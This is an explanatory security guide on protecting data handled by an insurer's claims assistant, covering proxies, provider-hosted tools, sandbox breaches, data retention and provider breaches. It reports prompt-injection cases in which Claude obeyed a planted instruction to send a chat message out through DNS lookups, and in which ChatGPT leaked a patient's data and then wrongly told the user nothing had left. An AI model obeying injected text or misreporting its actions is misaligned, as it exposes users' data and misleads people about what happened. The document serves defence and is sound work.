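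Google also offers a relaxed setting that permits reading from outside storage accounts, because many websites keep their images and pages there. Google Cloud's *Configure organization restrictions* explains that the strict setting would break these sites for staff. A claims server doesn't need to browse the web, so it can use the strict setting. The relaxed setting would let malware fetch commands from an outside storage account.

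OpenAI's header is narrower. OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* tells administrators to apply it to chatgpt.com, where it limits which company workspaces staff can use. Programs call OpenAI's models at a different address, so an operator that wants to restrict API accounts should check the keys in its own proxy. Even for ChatGPT, administrators need a separate rule to block people from using the service without logging in.

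All three headers depend on a proxy that decrypts traffic. The proxy must also overwrite any header of the same name that a program supplies, or a hijacked program could add the attacker's account to the permitted list. The provider applies the rule only when the header is present. Anthropic's *Tenant restrictions*, which covers its service for US government agencies, states that a request without the header faces no restriction. The operator therefore still needs a firewall that forces all traffic through the proxy.

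The provider's header doesn't suit the claims assistant, because the gateway calls the provider with its own key. The insurer has to check the account one step earlier, by letting the assistant use only the insurer's own gateway key. It needs a second check for the search company, which may not offer such a header.

### Allowing only some functions

A decrypting proxy can also limit which of the provider's functions a program can use. Providers usually give each function its own path, the part of a web address after the domain name. The insurer could allow the path for answering prompts and block the one for storing files. The insurer could also restrict requests by method, which indicates whether a request reads, adds or deletes something.

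This would have blocked the upload in both the Rehberger and PromptArmor demonstrations, but not Rehberger's first idea, which was to send the stolen data to the attacker's account as an ordinary chat message. He switched to the Files API because it was more effective. A path rule therefore makes theft less convenient, but an attacker's key still works on the path that remains open. An account check blocks that key, and a path rule can then remove functions that the insurer doesn't use even on its own account.

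AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets operators set both kinds of limit for Bedrock, its service for calling models from several companies. An operator can connect its cloud network to Bedrock through a private endpoint, which avoids the public internet, and attach a policy to that endpoint. The policy specifies who may call Bedrock through the endpoint, which actions they may take and on which resources.

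Operators have to write this policy themselves, because the default allows full access. AWS supplies a sample that permits only requests to run a model, but it accepts them from any identity, so an operator that copies it unchanged still lets requests through from any account. AWS's *Require organization membership to access VPC resources* includes an example policy for Amazon's storage service that accepts only identities and resources belonging to one organisation.

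### Controls that protect something else

A private connection would let the insurer close its route to the public internet, but data might still leave through the connection itself. OpenAI offers one on request to customers on Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI's *Private Link* explains that the connection changes only the network path. Requests still need an ordinary API key, and the file-storage functions are available in all four regions. OpenAI doesn't say that the link accepts only one customer's keys, so an operator should assume that an attacker's key might work too.

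Two other OpenAI controls, an IP allowlist and client certificates, protect the operator's own key. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* says that a customer can limit its keys to a list of up to 50 network addresses or address ranges. If a thief copies the insurer's key and tries it from home, OpenAI rejects the request. But the list applies only to the insurer's account. When someone uses the fraudster's key, even from inside the insurer's building, OpenAI would apply the settings of the fraudster's account, which he has no reason to restrict. Client certificates, which prove that a request comes from an approved machine, have the same limitation. OpenAI's *Mutual TLS* notes that they supplement API keys rather than replace them. Neither control works with OpenAI's private connection.

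The table below compares the controls for a program that calls a provider directly, assuming that all traffic passes through the operator's proxy or private endpoint.

| Control | File upload with an attacker's key | Model request with an attacker's key | Operator's stolen key used elsewhere | Unneeded data in a request on the operator's own account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address allowlist alone | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
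| Account check in the operator's proxy | Blocked | Blocked | Passes | Passes |
| Tenant-restriction header that covers the API | Blocked | Blocked | Passes | Passes |
| Rule that allows only the path for prompts | Blocked | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Private endpoint without a restrictive policy | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Provider's IP allowlist | Passes | Passes | Blocked | Passes |

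An operator can test the first two columns by opening a second account with the provider and trying that account's key from inside the sandbox. The request should fail if the restriction works. Anthropic's setup instructions suggest testing with the organisation's own key, which confirms that permitted traffic still gets through but doesn't check whether other keys are blocked.

### What still gets through

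These controls don't help when a request uses the correct address, key and function but its text contains data that shouldn't leave. A fraudster might submit a repair estimate containing instructions for the assistant to open other claimants' medical letters and include them in its next prompt. At the insurer's proxy, this would look like an ordinary request on the insurer's own account. The proxy can't block all free text, because the assistant uses it to describe every claim.

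This is much less serious than an upload to the fraudster's account, since he can't normally read what the insurer sends to its own account. But the gateway and the provider have received letters they didn't need, and either may keep a copy. If the provider stores the conversation and the fraudster has a leaked key to the insurer's account, he might be able to retrieve the letters, which is a good reason to use the IP allowlist where one is available. The letters could also come back in the model's answer. If the assistant then drafts a reply to the fraudster, the draft could include another patient's diagnosis, and the claims handler would have to notice it before sending the reply.

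The insurer can reduce this risk by having its own code refuse the assistant's requests for documents outside the current claim. A hijacked assistant could then send the provider little besides the fraudster's own papers and whatever the search for similar claims returns.

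## What runs on the provider's machines, where the organisation's sandbox does not reach?

The insurer's egress proxy can act only on connections that start inside the insurer's network. Hosted tools, such as web search and code execution, run on the provider's machines while the provider processes a request. They can open websites or run programs there, and none of that traffic passes through the insurer's proxy.

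The insurer's code can block an ordinary tool call, but the provider's API runs hosted tools itself, as Anthropic's *Server tools* explains. The provider runs its own agent loop, so the model can search, read the results and open a page within a single request. The insurer usually receives a hosted call together with its result, too late for its code to block the call.

### The tools on offer

The main providers' hosted functions fall into six groups.

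| Hosted function | Examples | What happens away from the operator's network |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Anthropic's API, ChatGPT | The model writes a query and reads the results |
| Page fetching | Anthropic's web fetch, Google's URL context for Gemini | The provider downloads a page for the model to read |
| Code execution | Anthropic's code execution tool, ChatGPT's data analysis, AWS's AgentCore Code Interpreter | The provider runs programs, often ones the model has just written |
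| File stores | Anthropic's Files API, OpenAI's file storage | The provider keeps documents for later requests |
| Saved conversations and memory | OpenAI's stored answers, Claude's search of past chats | The model can read earlier text that nobody sent again |
| Connectors on the provider's side | Anthropic's MCP connector, ChatGPT's Actions | The provider contacts another company's service |

A tool's name doesn't always show where it runs. Anthropic defines a Bash tool, but the customer's own program has to run the shell commands. Anthropic's code execution tool also runs Bash commands, but in a container on Anthropic's machines. A programmer who confuses the two could send work to the provider that the insurer meant to keep in its own sandbox.

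An operator that turns on Anthropic's web search may also start a hosted code sandbox. Starting with the versions dated February 2026, the web search and web fetch tools run code by default to filter what they find before the model reads it. The operator can prevent this with a setting that lets the model call the web tool only directly.

### A second path to the internet

Suppose a repair estimate includes the web address of the garage's price list. The insurer's proxy blocks the garage's site, so the claims program can't open the page itself. But a programmer has added the provider's fetch tool to the program's requests. A handler asks whether the garage charged its usual labour rate.

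The allowlist permits the gateway, so the request goes through it to the provider. The model calls the fetch tool with the garage's web address. The provider's servers download the page, and the model reads it and answers the question. The garage's web server records a visit from the provider's address, while the insurer's connection log shows an ordinary model call.

The insurer can find the visit if it logs the contents of answers. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, an answer includes the address, the page's text and the time of retrieval, and lists the number of fetches next to the token counts. A proxy that reads token counts to track spending, like simedw's, could record the number of fetches too. Status codes are less useful, because the API returns a success code even when the fetch fails. The bill may not help much either, since Anthropic charges only for the tokens the page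 adds.

This path can bring injected instructions in through a page and carry data out through an address. Web addresses often include parameters, extra pieces of text that the site receives with the request, and an older edition of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warns that the site's publisher may keep them. If a hijacked model could write its own addresses, it could send a diagnosis to a fraudster by opening a page on the fraudster's site.

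To prevent this, Anthropic lets Claude fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, whether in a user's message, a result from one of the customer's own tools, or an earlier search or fetch. Addresses that come out of hosted code don't count, presumably because code could assemble one from stolen data.

The rule is weaker than it looks when a program handles other people's documents. Willison, in *Claude API*, points out that such programs often paste untrusted text into the user's message. If the claims program does this with a repair estimate, the fraudster who wrote the estimate can choose which addresses are eligible. He can't put a diagnosis into an address in advance, because he doesn't know it. But if he supplies several addresses, he could still learn something from which one the model chooses, such as whether the insurer suspects fraud.

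Anthropic has since added a setting that excludes addresses found only in results from the customer's own tools. The setting would protect the insurer if its program delivered each estimate as a tool result. An address pasted into the user's message would still be eligible.

Anthropic acknowledges that some risk remains and advises against using the fetch tool where Claude processes untrusted input alongside sensitive data. A claims desk does this, so the insurer should leave the tool off unless it has a strong reason to use it.

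### Data that leaves in name lookups

Hosted code execution depends on the provider's network rules, just as local execution depends on the operator's. In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported that hosted sandboxes at Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS blocked ordinary web traffic but still allowed name lookups, which can carry hidden data to an attacker's server.

Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude's Sandbox* describes a data leak from Anthropic's sandbox. The researcher used an Anthropic subscription, Claude's default sandbox settings and a Google Drive connector. In the demonstration, a user asks Claude to summarise a document that looks like a company's policy on using AI. The document contains an instruction to test whether the sandbox blocks outside connections. Claude follows the instruction by copying an earlier chat message into the sandbox and sending it out in a DNS lookup.

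The chat and the code sandbox are separate environments, so the message wasn't in the sandbox until Claude put it there. Zenity Labs ran the test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and didn't measure how often the attack would succeed.

Zenity Labs reported the gap on 28 November 2025. Anthropic confirmed it on 4 December, and a retest on 12 December showed that the channel was closed. When the researcher tried again some months later, the same set-up worked because a newer deployment had undone the fix. Another researcher had already reported the recurrence to Anthropic.

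The second time, the researcher also used the replies to lookups to send commands into the sandbox. The attack began with an uploaded file of a type that can run code when a program loads it. Claude loaded the file to inspect it, without checking it first. On 29 May 2026 Anthropic closed the new report as a duplicate, reasoning that blocking the lookups would stop both the theft and the commands. Zenity Labs' timeline ends there and gives no date for a second fix, so an operator shouldn't assume that the channel is closed.

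These tests used Claude's own app, and the sandbox that Anthropic offers through its API may have different network settings. An insurer that wants to use the API sandbox should ask specifically about name lookups. An assurance that it has no internet access would not be enough, because the sandbox in Zenity Labs' test also appeared to have none.

OpenAI's case involved medical data like the insurer's. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a custom version of ChatGPT that researchers built to act as a personal doctor. A user uploaded lab results and described symptoms. The attacker's server then received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. Those few lines may be worth more to a thief than the original document.

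ChatGPT normally requires the user's approval before one of its Actions sends data to another company. No approval prompt appeared in this case because the model treated its code environment as unable to send anything out. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT confidently answered that it hadn't. A model's account of what happened in a hosted sandbox is therefore poor evidence. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

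AWS and the security company BeyondTrust disagreed about whether the gap was a flaw. AWS had advertised the Sandbox mode of AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service that runs code for agents, as offering "complete isolation with no external access". In September 2025, BeyondTrust reported that DNS lookups could still leave the sandbox (BeyondTrust, 2026). AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but soon rolled it back, and in December it decided to change the documentation instead. AWS said the service was working as expected because programs in the sandbox need lookups to reach Amazon's S3 storage service.

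That is a real technical need, but a customer who read "complete isolation" could not have guessed the exception. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS closed the channel in mid-April. *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) reported the same gap from research at another security company, Palo Alto Networks.

In the meantime, AWS had pointed customers who wanted full control to a different mode, which places the sandbox inside the customer's own cloud network. A test of that mode on 26 April 2026, described on the blog haitmg.pl, showed that name lookups could still carry data out unless the customer added a DNS firewall to filter them. AWS had tightened Sandbox mode by then, so a customer who had switched to the stricter-sounding mode without adding the firewall was more exposed to this attack than one who had stayed in Sandbox mode.

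How much an attacker could take also depended on what the sandbox could read. BeyondTrust found that a default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every S3 storage area and every stored secret in the customer's account. Some published examples for Code Interpreter used this role too. A customer can assign a much narrower role to limit what an attacker can take if the network rules fail.

An operator can block lookups in its own sandbox and repeat the test after every update, but the provider of a hosted sandbox decides when to deploy new software and may not announce it. Zenity Labs discovered by chance that Anthropic's gap had reopened, when the researcher reran the old test while writing up the results.

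### What the operator can enforce

The insurer can enforce two controls itself. It can refuse to send requests that switch on hosted tools, and it can run its own versions of the tools it needs. Account-wide switches and domain filters are settings that the provider applies, so they work only as well as the provider's software does.

To refuse such requests, the insurer needs a proxy that decrypts traffic or a gateway it runs itself. On Anthropic's API, hosted tools such as web search appear by name in the request's tool list, so ordinary code can find them. The proxy or gateway should permit only the tools the claims program needs. A list of forbidden tools would soon go out of date, because tool names can change with each version. The name of Anthropic's fetch tool, for example, includes a date and has had at least four versions.

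Some request headers, like the tool list, can make the provider's servers fetch outside material. Anthropic blocks these headers in Cowork for that reason, so the insurer's filter should check headers too.

The insurer should filter requests before they reach a company-run gateway, but the gateway could still add a hosted tool afterwards. The insurer can check the answers for calls to hosted tools it never enabled. This would catch a tool added through carelessness, but a dishonest gateway operator could remove the evidence.

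The insurer can sometimes stop a hosted call before it runs. If Claude calls a hosted tool and one of the insurer's own tools together, Anthropic's API returns both calls and doesn't run the hosted one until the insurer sends the next request. Before sending it, the insurer's code could inspect the address in the hosted call and abandon the conversation. This can't replace a filter, because the pause occurs only when Claude chooses to call both kinds of tool together.

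An account-wide switch, like the one in Claude's app for the code interpreter's network access, covers requests that bypass the insurer's filter, including those made with a stolen key. The claims assistant uses the gateway company's account with the provider, so the insurer would have to ask the gateway company to change the setting.

Domain filters are more selective. A request to Anthropic can list either the sites that web search or fetch may visit or the sites they may not, but not both. The program writes the list, so a hijacked model can't change it, but malicious code inside the program could leave it out. The insurer's proxy can guard against that by refusing any request without the correct list.

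The matching rules are easy to get wrong. An entry for a domain also covers all its subdomains. An entry that includes a path, such as one section of a website, works for web search but never matches in web fetch, so it cannot block that section from being fetched. The older edition of Anthropic's page also warns about look-alike names, in which a Cyrillic letter replaces a Latin one to give a different site a name that looks identical on screen.

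A filter may also stop working when an operator changes provider. Posit's *tool_web_fetch* documents a software library's fetch tool, which works with both Claude and Gemini but can limit domains only with Claude. An insurer that moves its assistant from one model to the other should test the filter again.

Some routes to a model lack a particular hosted tool. When Claude Opus 4.8 was current, Anthropic offered web fetch through its own API and Microsoft Foundry but not through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. An operator that never needs the tool could choose a route without it, but would need to keep checking that the provider hasn't added it.

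If the assistant needs to read web pages, the insurer can write its own fetch tool. The insurer's program then tries to open the page, and the egress proxy allows or refuses the connection. The insurer has one allowlist to maintain and one log to read. Text on a malicious page can still mislead the model.

### When a hosted sandbox is the safer choice

Running model-written code locally carries a risk that running a fetch tool does not, because a faulty or malicious program can damage whatever it can reach. With hosted code execution, the program runs on the provider's computer, away from the insurer's payments system.

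A large provider may also isolate code better than a small insurer could. In the Claude app, Anthropic runs code in containers on separate infrastructure and deletes each container's files after the session. The containers use gVisor, a widely tested tool that limits a program's access to the operating system. BeyondTrust criticised AWS's network rules but praised AWS for running code in a full virtual machine, and wrote that other vendors' isolation was less solid.

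The incidents partly support this view. Zenity Labs, Check Point Research and BeyondTrust all got data out of sandboxes and commands into them, but none reported breaking into another customer's sandbox. The separation between customers seems to have held, while controls on outgoing traffic failed. Local sandboxes have had similar failures, including the two bypasses of Claude Code's network controls, and a small operator may have nobody watching for new ones.

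But the insurer has an advantage over a general-purpose provider, because a program that adds up repair costs needs no network access. The insurer can run it in a container with no network connection, not even for name lookups, and pass back only the result. A provider's sandbox may need some network access, as AWS's did to reach S3, because different customers need different things.

The choice can therefore depend on the data. Checking the arithmetic in a repair estimate requires only prices and quantities, and a leak of those would do little harm, so a hosted sandbox is reasonable. With a doctor's letter, the provider already has the text in the prompt, so running code on it in a hosted sandbox exposes it to no one else as long as the sandbox works. If the sandbox fails, a stranger may receive the letter over a connection that the insurer can neither see nor block. An insurer that can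 run an isolated container should process such letters there.

An insurer that uses both kinds of sandbox also has to keep the letters out of any conversation where the hosted sandbox is switched on. Otherwise a hijacked model could copy a letter into it, as Claude did with the chat message in Zenity Labs' test.

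## What can happen to data once the provider holds it?

Even if the insurer turns off every hosted tool, the provider still receives each doctor's letter and may keep a copy. Deleting the letter from the insurer's machines doesn't delete that copy. The provider's staff, a court or a thief may be able to obtain it, and the insurer's egress proxy can't stop them.

### What providers keep, and for how long

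Many providers log prompts and answers to investigate abuse, such as a customer using a model to write malware. In 2025 OpenAI's standard limit for these logs was 30 days. An insurer sending 400 claims a day under such terms would have material from about 12,000 claims in the provider's logs at any time. The gateway company may keep a second set of logs under its own rules.

Other data stays because the customer uses a feature that needs storage, such as saved conversations or uploaded files. Batch jobs are an easily overlooked example. The customer uploads a file of many requests, and the provider processes them later. Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models (models that anyone can download) for other businesses, keeps these files until the customer deletes them. EconoTimes' *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* reports that Lin Qiao, the chief executive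 of Fireworks, said OpenAI, AWS and Google use a similar approach.

Providers also cache prompts. When many requests begin with the same text, the provider can save its intermediate calculations for that text and reuse them, which makes later requests faster and cheaper. The insurer's instructions are well suited to caching because they open every request. A cache entry usually lasts between a few minutes and a day.

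A provider may hold evaluation and training data for much longer. A customer may give a provider old conversations to train a model, or to test whether a new model performs as well as the current one. No daily task depends on these copies, so people can easily forget to delete them. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, shared records of coding sessions with Fireworks. Most dated from 2025, and an attacker copied them in the autumn of 2026.

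### What zero data retention covers

Under zero data retention, the provider agrees not to store a request or its answer after processing, apart from listed exceptions. OpenAI set out its version for its most advanced models in August 2026. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide from the AI consultancy Convective, divides that version into three promises: OpenAI does not keep prompts or answers after processing, its staff cannot review them, and it does not train models on business data unless the customer agrees.

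Customers have to qualify for these terms and confirm that their account has them. If an insurer skips this step, the provider may still keep ordinary logs of its data. The promise about staff doesn't cover software, so automated safety checks still process every letter.

Some records from these checks now go to the customer. In September 2026 OpenAI began introducing Private Safety Processing. When a safety check flags an exchange, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's cloud storage, where the customer must leave them for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index entry and sees the type and severity of the alert, but not the text. If the customer manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI cannot decrypt the record on its own.

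This keeps the letter out of OpenAI's storage, but the insurer now has another store of medical data to protect. If it has promised claimants that it will delete their letters within a week, it has to account for the 30-day copies too.

Legal duties are another exception. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires providers to report them.

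Zero data retention also conflicts with functions that need storage. At Fireworks, the setting covers a whole account and is off by default. Turning it on blocks new batch jobs and file uploads that need storage, but doesn't delete batch files the customer uploaded earlier. An insurer that turns it on should also delete its old files.

Every company that handles the text needs its own commitment to delete it. If the provider deletes a letter immediately but the gateway logs it for a month, a copy still exists for that month. The insurer can't see whether either company keeps its commitment, because a request looks the same from outside whether or not someone stores it.

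### When a court overrides deletion

A court can order a provider to keep data it had promised to delete. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. The newspaper and other news publishers argued that users' conversations might contain evidence, such as answers that reproduced their articles, and that OpenAI was deleting it.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

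According to OpenAI, the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers without zero data retention. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. It also did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of their requests to preserve. Ordinary API customers that had relied on the 30-day limit therefore lost it because of a lawsuit in which they had no part.

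OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep what it had already saved under the order. The company said it stored this data separately and that only a small legal and security team could access it. The order did not make anyone's conversations public, but in a later dispute the court required OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details.

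The exemption matters to an insurer because a deletion schedule limits how long data exists only in normal circumstances, while an agreement not to store the data leaves much less for a court to preserve.

### Two break-ins at Fireworks AI

Stored data also attracts thieves. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, and in October 2026 attackers got into its systems twice.

On 6 October Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to the company's first bulletin, which the security engineer Marc David (2026) summarises in *Fireworks AI Breach*, the intruder had reached environment variables (settings that a program reads when it runs) in customers' evaluation jobs. Some of these variables contained API keys and other secrets. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or live requests.

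The second break-in came through a cloud company that hosted research machines for Fireworks. Attackers breached that company on 23 October, and a day later an intruder used it to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised program there. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data.

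On 9 November Fireworks published wider findings from an investigation with the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attackers had reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, secrets, datasets and incomplete models. *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026), a German report by Marc David and KIberblick, collected most of the dates below from the companies' notices.

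| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds misuse of its internal credentials and starts containment |
| 7 October | An attacker uses compromised credentials to access Uber's data |
| 9 October | Fireworks tells Uber, which cuts off its access |
| 23 October | Attackers breach a cloud company that hosts Fireworks' research machines |
| 24 October | An intruder reaches Fireworks' development machines through that company |
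| 29 October | Cursor's extension marketplace offers a tampered extension for about 11 hours |
| 1 November | Cursor blocks the last attacker activity it has reported |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion about access to a small dataset, which Notion says held only synthetic test data |
| 3 November | Notion disconnects from Fireworks and has its data there deleted |
| 6 November | Fireworks warns Notion that the attackers may have accessed customer data |
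| 8 November | Fireworks confirms the affected dataset to Notion |
| 9 November | Notion contacts affected customers, and Fireworks publishes its wider findings |
| 10 November | Uber files notices with US state attorneys general |
| 13 November | Cursor publishes its account of the whole attack |

Uber, Notion and Cursor all trace their losses to Fireworks. But no one has publicly confirmed that one intrusion caused all three, and Fireworks has not explained how the attackers first got its internal credentials.

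### Why Uber's alerts did not fire

The attackers used valid credentials they had stolen from Fireworks to enter a cloud storage area that Uber had created for Fireworks's work. They accessed images of driving licences and extracted names, home addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. The breach affected 149,346 people, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026). An earlier count of 7,870, reported in Stan's *Uber drivers’ licence data stolen in Fireworks AI hack* (2026), covered only three states.

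Uber said its security systems raised no alert because the credentials were valid. Alarms triggered by failed logins or unknown accounts don't go off when an attacker uses an authorized account.

Other checks might have caught the attacker. A rule could have accepted the credentials only from Fireworks' network addresses, or raised an alarm when the account read far more images than usual. But an attacker operating from inside Fireworks would have had an approved address, and one who copied slowly might have stayed below the alarm's threshold.

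Fireworks found the misuse on 6 October, but the attacker could still access Uber's data on 7 October, and Uber didn't learn of the breach until two days after that. Only then could it disconnect Fireworks and change the credentials. If the insurer gives a provider a key to the insurer's storage, the key should expire within hours or days, so that the insurer depends less on the provider warning it quickly.

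Uber did limit the damage in one way, because the credentials gave access only to the storage area and the attackers could not use them to reach other Uber systems.

### Chats that Notion expected Fireworks to discard

Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, had customers' conversations with its AI assistant stolen. Notion used the model provider Fireworks both to run open-weight models in its product and to classify conversations for Insights, a feature that helps companies see how their staff use AI. The stolen transcripts came from the Insights work, and the theft affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces.

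Notion first called all the transcripts "unattributable", meaning that they did not include the author's name, the workspace or any results from tool calls. That offers limited protection, since a user may have typed a client's name or a password into the chat. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) later reported that the description applied to most of the transcripts. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) reported that by 17 November Notion had also disclosed the exposure of API keys for other companies' services.

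The theft surprised Notion because its contract barred Fireworks from keeping the conversations. During its investigation, Notion learned that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". Qiao's explanation that batch files stay until a customer deletes them may account for this. If Notion sent the conversations as batch jobs, the service's normal behaviour conflicted with the contract. It would still be unclear who should have noticed the conflict, because a customer with such a contract could reasonably expect the provider to set up its account to match.

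Notion's customers faced a similar gap. KIberblick points out that Notion promised Enterprise customers zero data retention for requests to model providers, but not for features such as Insights, for which Notion itself had to store chats. An insurer should therefore ask about data retention for each function it uses, including reports and dashboards that seem unrelated to the model.

### From old coding sessions to a tampered extension

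Cursor's losses spread furthest. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* reports that an attacker obtained an access key the company had issued to Fireworks and used it to copy data from a storage area where Cursor shared files with Fireworks.

The files were records of past sessions with Cursor's coding agent. They came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor had permission to use them for training. The key gave read-only access, which protected the files from tampering but did not keep them secret.

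Cursor had tried to remove credentials from the records but missed a few. Fewer than 0.01% of its customers had API credentials exposed. The missed credentials let the attacker get into online tools that Cursor's staff used. The attacker found archived source code, customer support emails, summaries of some coding conversations, and more credentials that users had sent to the support team.

The attacker used one stolen credential to access the cache that delivers extensions to Cursor's users, and on 29 October planted altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension there. Cursor offered these copies for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received one. Anthropic had not published the copies, and they were never on Open VSX, the separate marketplace that is the original source of the extensions.

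Cursor's *Security notice* explains that the extension tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to each computer. On most computers it lacked the administrator rights for the last step, so the attacker could not have logged in. It still sent details about the computer to the attacker and left behind software that could remain after the extension was removed.

A user could therefore receive malware through a company that had never dealt with Fireworks for that user. The extension didn't depend on whose records were in the storage area, so even someone who had always used Privacy Mode could have installed it.

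Cursor's monitoring detected the intruder, and several internal barriers held. The company distributes its main program from a separate system that the attacker never reached. Cursor later replaced every exposed credential it found, began searching more of its internal data for secrets, and restricted where suppliers' credentials would work.

### Stored copies and live requests

Most of the known losses came from data and keys that customers shared for training, evaluation or analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026), Fireworks found no effect on its inference service, which answers customers' live requests. Cursor also said its live requests were not exposed. A company that sent Fireworks only live requests under zero data retention would probably have lost much less, perhaps only account and billing details.

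The evidence for this is still provisional. In its first bulletin, Fireworks reported no evidence that attackers had accessed datasets, but a month later it said they had taken some. Its assessment of live requests could change too. Uber's case is harder to classify because the companies have not explained why Fireworks needed the licence images.

Even so, each victim could have reduced the harm by leaving less data with the provider. If Cursor had deleted the old sessions after use, its key would have opened an empty storage area. The attackers would have found fewer transcripts if Notion had deleted its classified chats. Uber might have been able to remove home addresses from the licence images, depending on what the work required.

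The insurer faces the same choice when it tests a new model. It could send five years of old claims, or it could invent 200 that cover the same kinds of injury and repair. The invented claims may miss odd cases that real ones contain, so the insurer might add a few real claims after redacting them and checking them for keys and passwords. It should also set a date to delete the test files and make sure someone deletes them.

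Evaluation jobs need the same care with keys. If a test has to call another service, the insurer can create a separate key with a small spending limit and no access to live claims, so that a thief who took it would gain very little.

### Account details at another supplier

Customers have less control over account details, which a provider may pass to its own suppliers. OpenAI used a company called Mixpanel to analyse visits to the website where customers manage their API accounts. On 9 November 2025 Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had copied some of this data.

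OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers among the data that may have been taken from Mixpanel. The attacker did not get prompts, answers, passwords or API keys. OpenAI received the affected dataset on 25 November, began notifying customers and stopped using Mixpanel. In December it clarified that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users.

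This was a much smaller loss than the ones at Fireworks, but it could help a fraudster who knows who manages the insurer's OpenAI account to send that person a convincing email, posing as OpenAI and asking for a key. The insurer can register the account under a shared work address, which reveals less about individual staff, and require a second proof of identity at login.

### The market for stolen model access

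Fireworks attributes the misuse of its credentials to a criminal group that resells access to AI models. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. The thief steals a key or other credential, sells access to the models it unlocks, and leaves the owner to pay.

Fireworks was one of many targets. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026), researchers at the security company Wiz, counted nine platforms that reported incidents in October 2026 and added three more in early November. They found no single flaw connecting the attacks, but public reports described intruders searching for stored settings, especially ones that gave access to AI models. One victim, the hosting company Zeabur, is closing because of its breach.

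Read and McCarthy tracked two keys that thieves stole from a vendor and used against the companies that owned them. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone tested each key with a single request. For several days the thieves sent only 14 to 120 requests a day, apparently to check that the keys still worked.

Then the thieves used one of the keys to send about 800,000 requests to Amazon's Bedrock over 30 hours, and about 90% succeeded. The key worked in many regions, so they could spread out their requests and avoid most rate limits. If the insurer handles 400 claims a day with five model requests each, it would take 400 days to send that many.

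Google researchers quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. At some organisations, the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access. The researchers also found that some groups now specialise in breaking in and leave the resale to others.

A stolen key exposes doctor's letters only if it also gives access to stored files or conversations. Even without that access, a thief who uses the key heavily may interrupt the claims desk, because the thief's requests count towards the same limits as the insurer's.

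The thieves in Wiz's cases sent their first test requests from a home internet address, although the keys had been used mainly from the vendor's systems. An IP allowlist limited to those systems would have blocked those requests. Restricting the key to one model and one region would have reduced the damage, and a spending limit would have capped the bill. A daily alert for unusual spending would probably have missed the small test requests, so the insurer should also look for requests from new addresses.

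### What encrypted traffic reveals

Information can leak without a stolen key or a break-in. TLS hides the text of a request and its answer, but anyone who can observe the connection, such as an internet service provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can still see how much data passes and when.

Many services stream a model's answer, sending each piece as soon as the model generates it. The pieces vary in length and in how long they take to generate, so each answer produces a pattern of packet sizes and delays. Answers on the same topic may have similar patterns.

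In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or tested whether encrypted traffic reveals the topic of a question. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, mixed them with more than 11,000 unrelated questions, and sent them all to 28 models. They then recorded the encrypted traffic and trained software to recognise the money laundering questions from packet sizes and timings alone.

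For many models, the software scored above 98% on a measure of how well it finds the target topic without raising false alarms. The researchers also estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering, for many models the software could still identify 5–20% of those conversations with no false alarms.

The attack reveals a topic but not the words, and the observer has to choose the topic and train the software in advance. An observer who learns that a claims desk discusses injuries has learned little. The risk is greater for someone who asks about a banned political movement, or for a law firm whose sudden interest in a particular kind of merger could be valuable to know about.

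OpenAI responded by adding a random amount of filler text to each piece of a streamed answer, and Microsoft did the same on Azure. Microsoft tested its change and judged that the attack was no longer a practical risk on Azure. Mistral and xAI also introduced protections. The researchers tried adding filler, grouping several pieces together and inserting false packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely.

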